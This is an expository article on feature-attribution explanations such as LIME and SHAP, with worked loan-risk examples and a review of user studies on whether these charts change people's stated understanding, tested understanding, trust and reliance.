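# Do feature-attribution explanations make people feel they understand an AI model, and why can that feeling fall while trust rises?

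## What a feature-attribution explanation tells a user, and what it leaves out

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each input a number for how much it pushed the prediction up or down. For example, a loan officer's screen might show a 50% risk of default for an applicant and, beside it, a bar chart of reasons: +15 percentage points for a missed payment and +15 for a short time in the current job. Designers add charts like this hoping that people will understand the model better and trust it when they should, but it is far from obvious that this happens. The chart may not make the officer feel that she understands the model better. Even if it does, a test might show that she can't predict what the model will do. Her feeling of understanding might even drop while her trust in the model, or her habit of following its advice, grows.

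A user first has to know what the bars in a feature-attribution chart mean. Even someone who reads every bar correctly can still have little idea how the model behaves.

### Local and global explanations

The officer's chart is a local explanation, which accounts for one prediction. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour overall, for instance as a rule that covers every applicant. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) links local understanding to the user's question "What did it just do?" and global understanding to "How does it work?"

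Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) point out in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* that someone who has only local explanations must infer the broader pattern from individual examples. This is risky because, as Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) warned in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, inputs that matter across the whole population may not matter for one case, and vice versa. They proposed showing the user several explained cases, which an algorithm picks to cover the model's behaviour without much repetition.

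### How LIME works

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour near one case. It needs no access to the inside of the complex model, only the ability to run it. The procedure goes like this:

1. Describe the case as a list of components that a person can recognise, each present or absent. For a text these are words, for an image patches of similar pixels, for a loan applicant facts such as the missed payment.
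2. Make many altered copies of the case by switching off random sets of components.
3. Run the complex model on every copy and record its output.
4. Weight each copy by how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a simple model to the recorded outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few components, so that errors on the close copies count most. The coefficients of that sum are the bars in the chart.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

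$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the complex model and $\mathcal{L}$ is the squared error of $g$ on the altered copies. The weight $\pi_x$ falls off with distance $D$ from the original case as $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, so the width $\sigma$ fixes how large a neighbourhood counts as "near". The term $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity, in practice often a hard cap on the number of components. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the result with a model that predicts flu: sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

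Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum will not match the complex model well if that model is highly nonlinear even close to the case being explained. They suggest estimating how good the fit is and showing the user that estimate along with the explanation.

### How SHAP works

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, produced the same kind of chart with a different method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). It uses a formula that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. In SHAP, the model's inputs are the team members and its prediction is the winnings.

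SHAP starts from a base value, which is the model's average output over some comparison group, usually the training data. This is the best guess about an applicant of whom one knows nothing. Now reveal the applicant's details one at a time and, after each, work out the average prediction for people who match what is known so far. Each detail moves the average up or down, and when the last detail is in, the average has become the model's actual prediction. The trouble is that the size of each move can depend on the order. SHAP therefore goes through every possible order and gives each input its average move:

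$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ inputs, $S$ is any group of inputs that leaves out input $i$, and $v(S)$ is the average output when only the inputs in $S$ are known. The term in square brackets is the change in that average when input $i$ also becomes known. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the fraction in front is the chance that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random order.

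Because every order begins at the base value and ends at the prediction, the bars must add up:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_d$$

with $\phi_0$ for the base value. This is the additivity property, and Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy. (Shapley had an axiom of the same name, additivity, but it concerns the sum of two games, a different matter.) *The Explanation Game* (2019) adds that $\phi_0$ need not be an average. It can be the output for a baseline that the designer picks, such as an empty string for a model that reads text.

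Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) built a loan interface of this sort in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* Its base value was 32%, the share of defaults in their data. A user who hovered over a cell could see, for example, that having three or more dependents lowered one applicant's risk by 7 percentage points from that base.

Lundberg and Lee also proved that Shapley's formula is the only additive attribution with local accuracy and two other properties: a missing input gets zero, and an input's number doesn't shrink when the model changes so that the input contributes more. LIME's explanations have the same additive form, but its usual weights don't guarantee that the bars sum to the prediction. The proof is a good argument for SHAP over its rivals if you want bars that add up. It doesn't show whether a loan officer needs such bars, and it takes $v$ as given.

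### The missed payment, worked in full

Suppose the model assigns a risk of 50% to applicants with both a missed payment (A) and a short job tenure (B), and 10% to everyone else. Half of applicants have A, half have B, and the two are independent, so a quarter have both. The average risk, which is the base value, is ¼ × 50% + ¾ × 10% = 20%.

Suppose an applicant has both a missed payment (A) and a short tenure (B). Revealing A first raises the estimated risk by 10 points, from 20% to 30%, which is the average risk among people with a missed payment, half of whom have a short tenure. Revealing B then raises it by 20 points, to 50%. In the opposite order, B adds 10 points and A adds 20. Each input therefore adds an average of (10 + 20) / 2 = 15 points, and 20 + 15 + 15 = 50.

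Now consider an applicant with the missed payment (A) but a long job tenure, so B is absent. If A comes first, it again raises the average from 20 to 30, and the absence of B then lowers it by 20, to 10. If the absence of B comes first, it lowers the average from 20 to 10, and adding A then changes nothing. The missed payment therefore gets (10 + 0) / 2 = +5, and the long tenure gets (−20 − 10) / 2 = −15. Added to the starting average, these again give the model's output: 20 + 5 − 15 = 10.

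The same arithmetic gives the charts for all four kinds of applicant:

| Applicant | Model's risk | Base value | Bar for payment history | Bar for job tenure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment, short tenure | 50% | 20% | +15 | +15 |
| Missed payment, long tenure | 10% | 20% | +5 | −15 |
| No missed payment, short tenure | 10% | 20% | −15 | +5 |
| No missed payment, long tenure | 10% | 20% | −5 | −5 |

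*Understanding Tree SHAP for Simple Models*, a page in the SHAP software documentation, has an example with the same structure on a scale from 0 to 1. Its numbers match these after rescaling.

The same missed payment receives +15 in one chart and +5 in another, though the model has not changed. This happens because the two factors interact and SHAP splits their joint effect between them. SHAP interaction values, which are calculated separately, can isolate that effect. In both charts above, a missed payment on its own is worth +10. The combination is worth another +10 when both factors are present and −10 when only the missed payment is, and half of that goes into each factor's ordinary bar. An officer who sees only the ordinary bars can't tell how much of each comes from the interaction.

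The +5 is also odd because the missed payment makes no difference for an applicant with a long job tenure, whose risk is 10% with or without it. SHAP's *Explaining a simple OR function* gives a similar example, a toy version of the Titanic in which all women and all children survive. A young boy's sex gets a negative number even though his age alone guarantees that he lives. The page's explanation is that SHAP values count the effect an input has before the other inputs are known. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) argues that such numbers are wrong. It proves that inputs irrelevant to a prediction can get non-zero values and relevant ones can get zero, and it predicts that this will mislead decision makers. Both positions are right about the arithmetic, but they differ on what the bar should show. An officer who wants to know what mattered for this applicant would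 probably side with the 2023 paper.

The other lesson concerns what would happen if something changed. The officer looks at the first chart, +15 and +15, and asks what the risk would be if the applicant had no missed payment. The natural move is to take away the bar: 50 − 15 = 35%. The right answer is 10%. Removing either factor alone cuts the risk by 40 points, and removing both cuts it by the same 40. She could not have worked this out from the chart, because a model in which each factor separately added 30 points to a base of −10 would yield exactly the same picture for this applicant. (A risk below zero is absurd, but the chart would not reveal it.)

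Part of the difficulty is that attributions depend on what the output is compared with. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, read a set of Shapley values as the answer to the question "why this output rather than the average one?" They point out that there may be no case with the average output. In this example, the average risk is 20%, but no applicant has that risk. If the comparison is with applicants who have neither factor, the base value is 10% and the bars become +20 and +20. If it is with applicants who have only the missed payment, the missed payment gets 0 and the short tenure gets +40, which is exactly how many points removing the short tenure would take off the risk. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with the function $x_1 x_2$, where moving the reference point shifts the credit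 from an even split to one input alone. They conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions, and that people who report attributions should state those assumptions.

LIME gives different numbers again. Suppose it takes the applicant with both factors and tests four copies, one for each combination of A and B switched on or off. If the copies count equally, the best-fitting sum gives each factor 20 points and a total of 40%, while the model's output is 50%. If a copy's weight halves for each factor switched off, the bars rise to about 27 points and the total to about 46%. As the neighbourhood shrinks, each bar approaches 40 points. This correctly gives the effect of removing one factor, but it implies that removing both would lower the output by 80 points, when the actual drop is 40.

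The officer may feel informed by one chart and puzzled by two. From the first, she concludes that a missed payment changes the risk score by 15 points. The second contradicts that rule, and nothing on the screen explains why. But the two charts together give her more information about the model than the first alone, and with all four risk scores in front of her, she could work out the true rule. Her feeling of understanding could well fall even though she has learned more about the model.

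### Beyond the toy example

Attributions can also mislead people about "what if" questions when a model has only one input. Kumar and colleagues give an example with a single input $x$, which has mean 0 and variance 1, and a score of $2 - (x-1)^2$. A person with $x = 1$ scores 2 and the average score is 0, so $x$ gets an attribution of +2. Any change to $x$ would lower this person's score, which is already at its maximum, even though the positive attribution seems like a reason to raise $x$ further.

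In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) turned examples of this kind into a general theorem. It covers methods, such as SHAP, whose bars sum to the gap from the baseline and which treat each input separately when the model has no interactions. If the class of models is rich enough, as ordinary neural networks are, a user who has only the attribution cannot be sure of doing better than a random guess at whether raising an input would raise or lower the output. This is a worst-case result about reading the bars in a way that works for every model in the class, and somebody who knows more about the model can do better. The researchers recommend running the model again with the input changed, which would take the loan officer seconds if the interface let her do it.

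Even in a linear model, an input's bar can differ from the effect of changing that input. Lundberg and Lee show that the bar is the input's weight times the difference between its value and the average. If a missed payment always adds 20 points to the predicted risk and half of applicants have one, the bar is +10 for every applicant with a missed payment. Removing the missed payment would still cut the risk by 20 points, twice the bar.

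One could instead design attributions to advise applicants. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) shows that, for some continuous models, any attribution method that points every user towards a change that would improve the outcome must jump suddenly between some nearly identical cases, so two almost identical applicants may get very different charts.

The worked example assumes that A and B are independent, but in real data missed payments and short job tenure may well go together. Someone then has to decide what "not knowing" an input means. The software can fill in the unknown input from the whole population, or only from people who match the applicant on the known inputs. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two methods give the same result only when inputs are independent. Kumar and colleagues criticize both. Filling in from everyone runs the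 model on combinations that hardly ever occur, where its output means little. Filling in from similar people can give credit to an input the model never uses, because it correlates with one it does use.

Finally, the bars describe only the model. A bar of +15 for a missed payment is not evidence that missing a payment causes default. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) stress in *Feature salience* that an input can have a high score without carrying any information about the real outcome.

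### Four outcomes that researchers measure

An experimenter who gives people such charts can measure several things, and it matters a good deal which.

Stated understanding is a person's own rating of how well she understands the model. For example, she might rate how much she agrees with the statement "From the explanation, I understand how the app works," a typical item from a scale by Hoffman and colleagues, reprinted in *Features of Explainability* (2022).

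Tested understanding is how well the officer answers questions about the model that have right answers. In forward simulation, for instance, she predicts what the model will output for a new case. Chromik and colleagues showed people a loan request and asked them to choose the model's prediction from five ranges, from 0–20% to 81–100%. The officer with the first chart could face such a question about an applicant with a missed payment and a long job tenure. If she answers 35%, she is wrong, however well she thinks she understands the model. People tend to think they understand how something works until they are asked to explain it, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth.

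Stated trust is a user's own rating of how much they trust the model. One item on the trust scale in *Features of Explainability* reads, "I am confident in the app. I feel that it works well."

Reliance is a behaviour, measured by how often a loan officer follows the model's advice, whether that advice is right or wrong. An officer who meant to approve a loan but refuses it after seeing the model's 50% score has relied on the model. When the advice is a number, researchers can also measure how far people move towards it. If the officer's own estimate was 20%, the model's was 50%, and she settles on 35%, she has moved halfway. Following the model when it is wrong is overreliance, so researchers can't judge whether a high rate of reliance is good or bad without knowing how often the advice was correct.

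Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, argue for distinguishing trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. The two do not always match, because workload, self-confidence and the risks of the task also affect what people do. An officer may trust the model and still go with her own judgement, or follow a model she doubts because forty files are waiting. Researchers have not always made this distinction. Scharowski and colleagues cite one experiment that defined trust as the share of cases in which people followed the machine, and another that measured it with a questionnaire. A claim that explanations "increase trust" can therefore refer to either attitude or behaviour, so the reader has to check how the study measured trust.

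## Do attributions raise stated understanding compared with no explanation?

To test whether attribution charts make people feel they understand a model, an experimenter has to withhold the charts from some of them. Suppose one group of loan officers sees the 50% risk score with its attribution bars, and another sees only the score. Both groups review the same files and then rate how well they understand the model. If the officers with the chart give higher ratings, the chart has raised stated understanding.

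Officers without the chart won't rate their understanding at zero, because they have seen thirty applicants with their scores, and people form theories from far fewer examples. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 undergraduates to think aloud while they guessed a model's output for cases with five attributes each, such as the pH and alcohol content of a wine. Students who saw no explanation still picked out a few attributes that seemed to matter and ignored the rest. One of them dismissed pH because of a single earlier wine. So the chart has to add to a feeling of understanding that practice has already produced.

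### A task people know and a task they don't

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, ran this comparison on two tasks. In one, 782 people predicted whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people predicted whether a patch of forest was mainly spruce or fir. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about forests.

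Each person handled 32 cases. The model had high confidence in some of its predictions and low confidence in others. For every case the participant made a prediction, saw the model's, and then gave a final answer. What came with the model's prediction depended on the group:

- nothing (the control group)
- feature importance, which shows how much each input matters but not in which direction
- feature contribution, which is feature attribution under another name
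- nearest neighbours, which are known cases similar to the one at hand
- counterfactuals, which are changes to the inputs that would have flipped the prediction

Afterwards, Wang and Yin measured both tested and stated understanding.

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 papers with user studies, reports that stated understanding rose with feature-based explanations, nearest neighbours and counterfactuals. It reports a rise in tested understanding only with feature importance and counterfactuals. People who saw similar cases (nearest neighbours) apparently felt that they understood the model better without getting more answers right.

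Wang and Yin also measured trust calibration, which is how well people avoid following the model's wrong predictions (overtrust) and rejecting its right ones (undertrust). It therefore measures people's reliance on the model rather than their attitude toward it. According to Rong and colleagues, feature-based explanations improved calibration only slightly, and the result for counterfactuals was inconclusive. Of the three outcomes, people's stated understanding was the easiest to change.

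How much the explanations helped depended on the task. *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Wang and Yin's longer 2022 version of the study, added a third experiment and a more complex model. Many of the explanations did not improve understanding, calibration or awareness of the model's uncertainty on the task that people knew little about. Feature contribution improved more of these outcomes on the familiar task, even when the model was complex.

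One plausible reason is that people can check a bar only against what they already believe. Most people expect a long criminal record to raise the risk of reoffending, so when the bar for prior convictions points that way, they can feel that they understand how the model works. Few people have any expectation about what an area's elevation implies for spruce, so they have nothing to check that bar against. If this is right, some of the gain in stated understanding on familiar tasks comes from people agreeing with the model, which doesn't mean they can predict what it will do next.

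However, Wang and Yin could not assign familiarity at random, and their two tasks also differ in data, stakes and participants. The forest experiment's smaller sample probably doesn't explain the difference in results. If the five groups in each experiment were equal in size, about 156 people saw each version of the recidivism task and 112 saw each version of the forest task. A simple comparison of two groups would then have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.32 standard deviations in the recidivism task and 0.37 in the forest task. The forest experiment could have missed a small effect, but it was only slightly more likely to do so than the recidivism experiment.

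### Why this verdict, and how the model works

In *Explanation matters*, Hamm, Klesel and colleagues (2023) used a task anyone can do, comparing two signatures, so unfamiliarity should not have been much of an obstacle. They recruited staff of a large insurance organisation and people to whom those staff forwarded the invitation. Each participant saw 20 pairs of signatures and had to decide whether the second signature in each pair was a forgery of the first, which was genuine. They also saw a neural network's prediction for each pair, which was correct for 16 of the 20.

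The control group saw only the verdict. The treatment group also saw a SHAP explanation, which marked in red the pixels that suggested a forgery and in green those that suggested a genuine signature. They could adjust the colouring's sensitivity with a slider.

Afterwards, everyone used a seven-point scale to rate five statements about how understandable the system was. Hamm and colleagues dropped one negatively worded statement to make the measure more consistent. On the other four, the average was 4.24 without SHAP and 4.58 with it. The 0.34-point difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation and is not statistically significant (p = 0.31). Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published means and spreads, runs from about −0.3 to +1.0.

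Hamm and colleagues then compared the groups on each statement and found a significant difference on only one: "The AI dashboard made its reasoning process clear to me." Its average was 3.74 without SHAP and 4.65 with it, a difference of half a standard deviation (p = 0.03). They used this statement alone as their measure from then on, and based on it their conclusion that SHAP had a small but significant effect. Since the four-item average rose by 0.34 and this item by 0.91, the other three must have risen by only about 0.15 on average.

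They interpret the first statement as being about the reasons for a particular recommendation, and the others as being about the system as a whole. One of the others, for instance, is about whether the dashboard's "inner workings" were easy to understand. This is the difference between local and global understanding, and one would expect this result from a local explanation. The loan officer could reasonably agree that she sees why this applicant got 50% but disagree that she understands the model.

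It is a good hypothesis, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. Hamm and colleagues picked the item after seeing which one differed. With five independent items and no real effect, the chance that at least one would look significant is 23%. (The items overlap in meaning, so the true figure is lower.)

The exclusions are a bigger problem. The experiment began with 39 people in the control group and 67 in the treatment group. Hamm and colleagues then removed the 27 people in the treatment group who had used the slider five times or fewer, but they could not remove the matching people from the control group. The people who kept using the slider may well be those who found the colours informative. If the 27 would have rated the reasoning no clearer than the control group did, the difference for everyone who received SHAP would be 0.54 points instead of 0.91, which is too small to reach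 significance with groups of this size. The comparison with all 67 is the relevant one for a designer who wants to know the effect of adding SHAP to a screen, because some of her users will also ignore the feature.

SHAP made no difference to stated trust, with the two groups giving almost the same answers to statements such as "I feel I can count on Artificial Intelligence". Across the whole sample, though, people who found the reasoning clearer also reported more trust, and clarity ratings accounted for about 13% of the variation in trust. Both findings can hold because 13% corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.36. Even if clarity caused trust, a rise of half a standard deviation in clarity would raise trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations, which an experiment with 79 people would usually miss. Clarity may also not cause trust at all. People who enjoyed using the dashboard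 rated its reasoning as clearer, and this link was slightly stronger than the effect of SHAP on clarity, so a general liking for the tool could raise both ratings.

The control group saw only the network's outputs, yet they rated their understanding at 4.24 on average, slightly above the midpoint of the scale. That is almost three points below the maximum, so a ceiling effect can't explain why SHAP had so little effect. But such a rating from people who saw no explanation does suggest that the ratings reflect something besides knowledge of the model, such as a sense that the task went smoothly. When ratings start high for reasons like that, an explanation can add less, and it might even lower them by showing people that the model is more complicated than they had assumed.

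### How often ratings rise

Rong and colleagues sorted the results of their surveyed papers by whether explanations of any kind improved an outcome compared with no explanation. Counting the papers in each group gives this:

| Outcome | Papers with a rise | Papers with a fall, no clear change or mixed results | Papers in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated understanding | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Tested understanding | 8 | 7 | 4 |
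| Trust (ratings or behaviour) | 9 | 9 | 1 |

The evidence that explanations help is much stronger for stated understanding than for other outcomes. Rong and colleagues conclude that explanations improve stated understanding, but they call the evidence on trust unclear.

Of the eight papers that found a rise in stated understanding, only four tested feature-based explanations. These include Wang and Yin's paper and the loan experiment by Chromik and colleagues, in which participants' ratings at first rose from 4.33 to 4.75 on a seven-point scale. The other four tested things such as examples, rules or Facebook's own explanations of its news feed. Three further papers did not report a significant rise. One found that feature importance could distract people. Another compared transparent models with black boxes and found no significant change in ratings. In the third, by Cheng and colleagues,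 people who could see the inside of the model did better on the test but did not rate their understanding significantly higher.

Luck alone is unlikely to explain the eight rises, because Rong and colleagues counted a result as positive only if it was statistically significant. If explanations had no effect, a single test at the usual 5% level would show a significant rise about one time in forty, so it would take about 320 studies to produce eight. But most researchers test several kinds of explanation or several questions, as Hamm and colleagues did, which gives them more chances to find a rise by luck. Results showing no effect are also harder to publish. The ratio of eight to three therefore probably overstates how reliably explanations raise ratings of understanding.

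The count is also crude. It records Wang and Yin's paper as a single rise, although their two tasks led to different conclusions. It gives a study of 80 people the same weight as one of 800, and it doesn't measure the size of the effect. A meta-analysis can fix these problems by pooling effect sizes, but Nitsche, Kühl and Vössing pooled results on decision performance rather than understanding. These are different outcomes, because people can make better decisions by following a good model they don't understand.

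Hamm and colleagues summarise two experiments whose results match those of most studies. Meske and Bunde (2022) gave 550 people a tool for detecting hate speech. When the tool highlighted the words behind its classification, people scored higher on a measure of their mental model of it and rated it as more trustworthy. Schrills and Franke (2020) showed 83 people a table of a classifier's outputs, either alone or with a heat map of the pixels that influenced them. The heat maps improved what they call the system's observability but not its perceived trustworthiness.

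### Compared with what?

Rong and colleagues found 22 papers that measured stated understanding, but only 11 of them appear in the comparison with no explanation. Many experiments compare explanations with one another. Rong and colleagues point out that one explanation will always rate highest in such a comparison, though it may be no better than no explanation. Some of the newest results are of this kind. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) found that adding text from a language model to a chart raised ratings by 0.35 on a five-point scale. Their baseline was the chart without the text, so this result is not evidence that charts beat bare predictions.

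Two sources from 2025 include a prediction with no explanation. In the loan experiment of *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people used one of five versions of the screen and rated how well they understood the information from the AI. The ratings differed across the versions (p = 0.045). The significant difference was between the prediction alone and counterfactual explanations (p = 0.039), and the paper reports no such difference for feature-based explanations. Yet eight participants praised the feature-based explanations as helpful and clarifying. Asking people whether they like an explanation can therefore mislead, because they can find it helpful without rating their understanding any higher than people who never saw it.

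One participant in that experiment found the explanation useful but had trouble trusting it without knowing how the AI worked inside. This is close to what Hamm and colleagues proposed, because the participant benefited from an explanation of one case but still lacked an explanation of the model.

The other source, *ContextualSHAP* (2025), is more favourable to charts. It summarises an earlier survey by the same researchers, who compared a bare classification, a LIME or SHAP chart, and a chart with a summary written by ChatGPT. People rated the bare classification least understandable, the chart with text most understandable, and the chart alone in between. The chart alone therefore raised stated understanding compared with no explanation, but the paper's account of the survey gives no figures for the size of the increase.

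### The form of the display

The same attributions can produce different feelings depending on how they are presented. Bin Rawshan and colleagues gave students either signed bars, which show whether an attribute pushed towards or against the prediction, or unsigned bars, which show only how important it was. With signed bars, every student ended up adding the bars on each side to see which total was larger. Most looked mainly at the longest bars.

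Participants responded to the unsigned bars in several ways. Some looked for earlier cases with similar values on the important attributes. Some tried to work out the missing signs from memory. Others looked for patterns in the importance scores and ignored the wine's attribute values, which can't work well because an attribute's importance depends on its value. A few became confused and went back to guessing as if they had no explanation. One student relied on the importance scores a good deal but towards the end felt they "didn't really make sense", because predictions based on them were sometimes wrong.

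These observations come from only 20 students and concern how they reasoned, not how they rated their own understanding. Still, they suggest why signed attributions might feel more satisfying. An officer who adds the SHAP bars to the base value will always reach the model's prediction, even if she knows nothing about how missed payments and job tenure interact. Because this works for every applicant whose chart she can see, she could easily mistake it for understanding the model.

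Other people find the attribution chart itself hard to read. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) describes how experts reacted to several kinds of explanation in a study of what the EU's data protection law requires. Their verdicts on a SHAP plot included "somewhat useful", "uninformative" and "too difficult for me". One participant thought SHAP made the model understandable, while two others thought it could mislead. Several problems came from the graphic design, and one expert said text was usually easier to follow than plots.

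The higher ratings for charts with text in *ContextualSHAP* and in the experiment by Truss and colleagues fit this complaint. So does a study by He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, who found that people understood an AI system better when they could explore explanations in a conversation than when they had a dashboard. When an experiment finds that attributions add nothing, the reason may therefore be how they were drawn. But fluent text may also make people feel they understand more whether or not they do, so a designer can't tell from a rating alone whether text has improved people's understanding or only their sense of it.

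### A small rise, most of the time

Attributions probably make people feel they understand a model somewhat better than a prediction alone does. In studies that report ratings on a seven-point scale, the rise is a third to half a point, but the only randomised estimate in that range, 0.34, has an interval that includes zero. The effect is likely to be larger when people are asked why the model made a particular prediction, and close to zero when they are asked how it works overall or when they know little about the task.

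The direction of the effect is fairly secure, since it recurs across tasks as different as recidivism and hate speech. Its size is uncertain because the evidence comes from a few experiments with different questions and charts, and the exclusions in the signature experiment probably make its estimate too high. A loan company that added SHAP bars to its officers' screens could expect a modest improvement in the officers' ratings of their own understanding, though finding none would not be surprising.

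## Does stated understanding survive a test?

Even if the loan officers rate their understanding a third of a point higher once they have SHAP bars, the company still doesn't know whether they have learned anything about the model. It could find out by showing them new applicants and asking what the model will predict. Psychologists ran similar tests with zippers and can openers long before SHAP existed, and found that people usually rate their own understanding lower after they have had to use it.

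### The illusion of explanatory depth

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this effect the illusion of explanatory depth in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002). *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a 2024 paper on the same effect, describes their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper.
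3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them.
4. They answered a question about each that required knowledge of the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

Ratings were lower after the explanations than before. People overrate some kinds of knowledge more than others. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, report that the illusion was absent for procedures and much weaker for facts and stories than for devices. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, writes that most people overestimate their understanding, and that scientists may not be so different from everyone else.

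Rozenblit and Keil proposed four causes, which Chromik and colleagues summarise:

- People overestimate how much they will remember of what they have seen.
- Someone who can name the main parts of a system assumes that she knows how it works, even if she knows little about what goes on inside those parts.
- It is hard to say what a complete explanation would contain, whereas anyone can tell whether she knows the name of a capital city.
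- Most people rarely have to explain complicated things, so they seldom discover that they can't.

Chromik and colleagues expected the first two to affect people who use SHAP. After a dozen charts, the loan officer may remember only that missed payments are bad, and forget that the bar was +15 for one applicant and +5 for another. She can also name every input and has seen a number beside each, so she may feel that she knows how the model combines them.

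*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests another cause, which is that people mistake what they can easily look up for what they know. An officer who sees an explanation for every applicant on her screen has little reason to notice which part of that knowledge is her own.

People may also interpret the rating question differently from one rating to the next. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) points out that "How does this work?" can be a request for operating instructions or for an account of the mechanism. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested this idea on 83 students, using a zipper and a hand-operated air pump. Some students first rated their general understanding of each device, as in the original experiment, while others first rated how well they understood its physical workings. The more specific question reduced the later fall in ratings by 0.6 standard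 deviations and eliminated it for the air pump. Much of the illusion may therefore arise because people first rate their knowledge of what a device does and later rate their knowledge of its mechanism. A statement such as "I understand how the app works" can be read in the same two ways.

Meyers and colleagues (2023) found in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* that even explaining something unrelated can expose the illusion of understanding. So when people rate their understanding lower after a test, the drop may partly reflect a general loss of confidence, not only a gap they found in their knowledge of that system.

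### The same procedure with SHAP

Chromik and colleagues adapted this procedure to their loan interface. Their model used seven inputs and was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees (here 100). The screen showed 16 loan requests at a time and shaded each input red if it raised the predicted risk or blue if it lowered that risk. Participants could view 16 more requests, or invent an applicant and see the model's prediction.

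On the seven-point scale, a rating of 1 meant that people thought they could name the model's inputs and what it predicts. A 4 meant they thought they understood the relative importance of the inputs, and a 7 meant they thought they understood how much each value counts and how the inputs interact.

Chromik and colleagues ran the experiment with 107 people online and with 40 others over video calls, where a moderator was present. The average ratings were:

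| Stage just completed | Online (107 people) | Moderated (40 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Studying predictions without explanations | 4.33 | (stage left out) |
| Exploring the SHAP explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| Writing an explanation of the model | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| Answering eight test questions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| Seeing the test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

Ratings rose by 0.42 points when the online participants were shown SHAP explanations. But everyone had already studied the predictions without explanations, so some of that rise could come from the extra time with the data.

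Writing an explanation of 50 to 100 words lowered people's average rating of their own understanding by 0.65 points in the moderated experiment, where 19 of the 40 participants lowered their ratings. Online, the average fell by only 0.14 points, which was not significant. Chromik and colleagues think effort explains the difference. The moderated participants spent about 10 minutes exploring the explanations and 11 minutes writing, compared with 4 and 7 minutes online. This is plausible, but the two groups were also recruited from different places (a university mailing list and a crowdsourcing site), so effort may not be the whole reason.

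Answering the test questions changed people's ratings of their understanding little, presumably because a person who gets a question wrong often doesn't know it. Online, ratings fell sharply only when people saw their answers next to the model's. At that point 72 of the 107 lowered their rating, and the average dropped by 0.99 points.

Their scores were poor. On average, the online participants got 2.66 of the eight questions right and the moderated participants got 2.85, while random guessing would have given them 1.86. (Six questions had five options and two had three.) Both groups did significantly better than chance, and their wrong answers were also closer to the truth than random guesses would be. They had learned something about the model, but nobody took the test after seeing only the predictions, so the experiment can't show how much of that knowledge came from SHAP.

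The gap between ratings and scores is weaker evidence that people overrated their understanding than it seems. A rating of 4.75 on this scale means that a person thinks they know which inputs matter most, and perhaps a little more. Most of the test required people to place an applicant's risk within a range of about 20 percentage points, which takes knowledge of how the inputs combine. A person's rating could therefore be accurate even if they failed the test. Some of the final fall in ratings may have come from people who began to judge their understanding by what the test required.

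Participants also had more information when they gave their lowest ratings than at any earlier stage. Along with their results, they saw the model's prediction for each test applicant and the SHAP explanation for it. One participant in the moderated experiment said that if he did the task again, he "would gain a much better understanding". In the moderated experiment, 85% of participants agreed that the procedure had helped them judge their own understanding, as did 69% online.

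Observations of six people who thought aloud suggest the limits of their knowledge. One looked for rules "that always apply". Another decided that credit history went along with the prediction, but then called up more requests and found a case that broke the rule. All six noticed that the inputs interact, but they often misjudged how much this mattered. Some assumed that increasing an input must always move the risk in the same direction, and they called the AI illogical when it didn't. The loan officer with her +15 and +5 is in the same position.

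People's ratings of their own understanding rose when they saw only the attributions, and fell after they had to explain the model or saw their mistakes. People are therefore wrong to cite the experiment as evidence that SHAP makes users feel they understand less. The experiment also didn't measure trust, so we can't tell from it whether people trusted the model less after seeing how badly they had predicted it.

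### Do people with higher ratings score better?

Even if everyone overrates their own understanding, the ratings could still be useful. The company could use them to compare two officers, or two versions of the screen, as long as higher ratings went with higher test scores.

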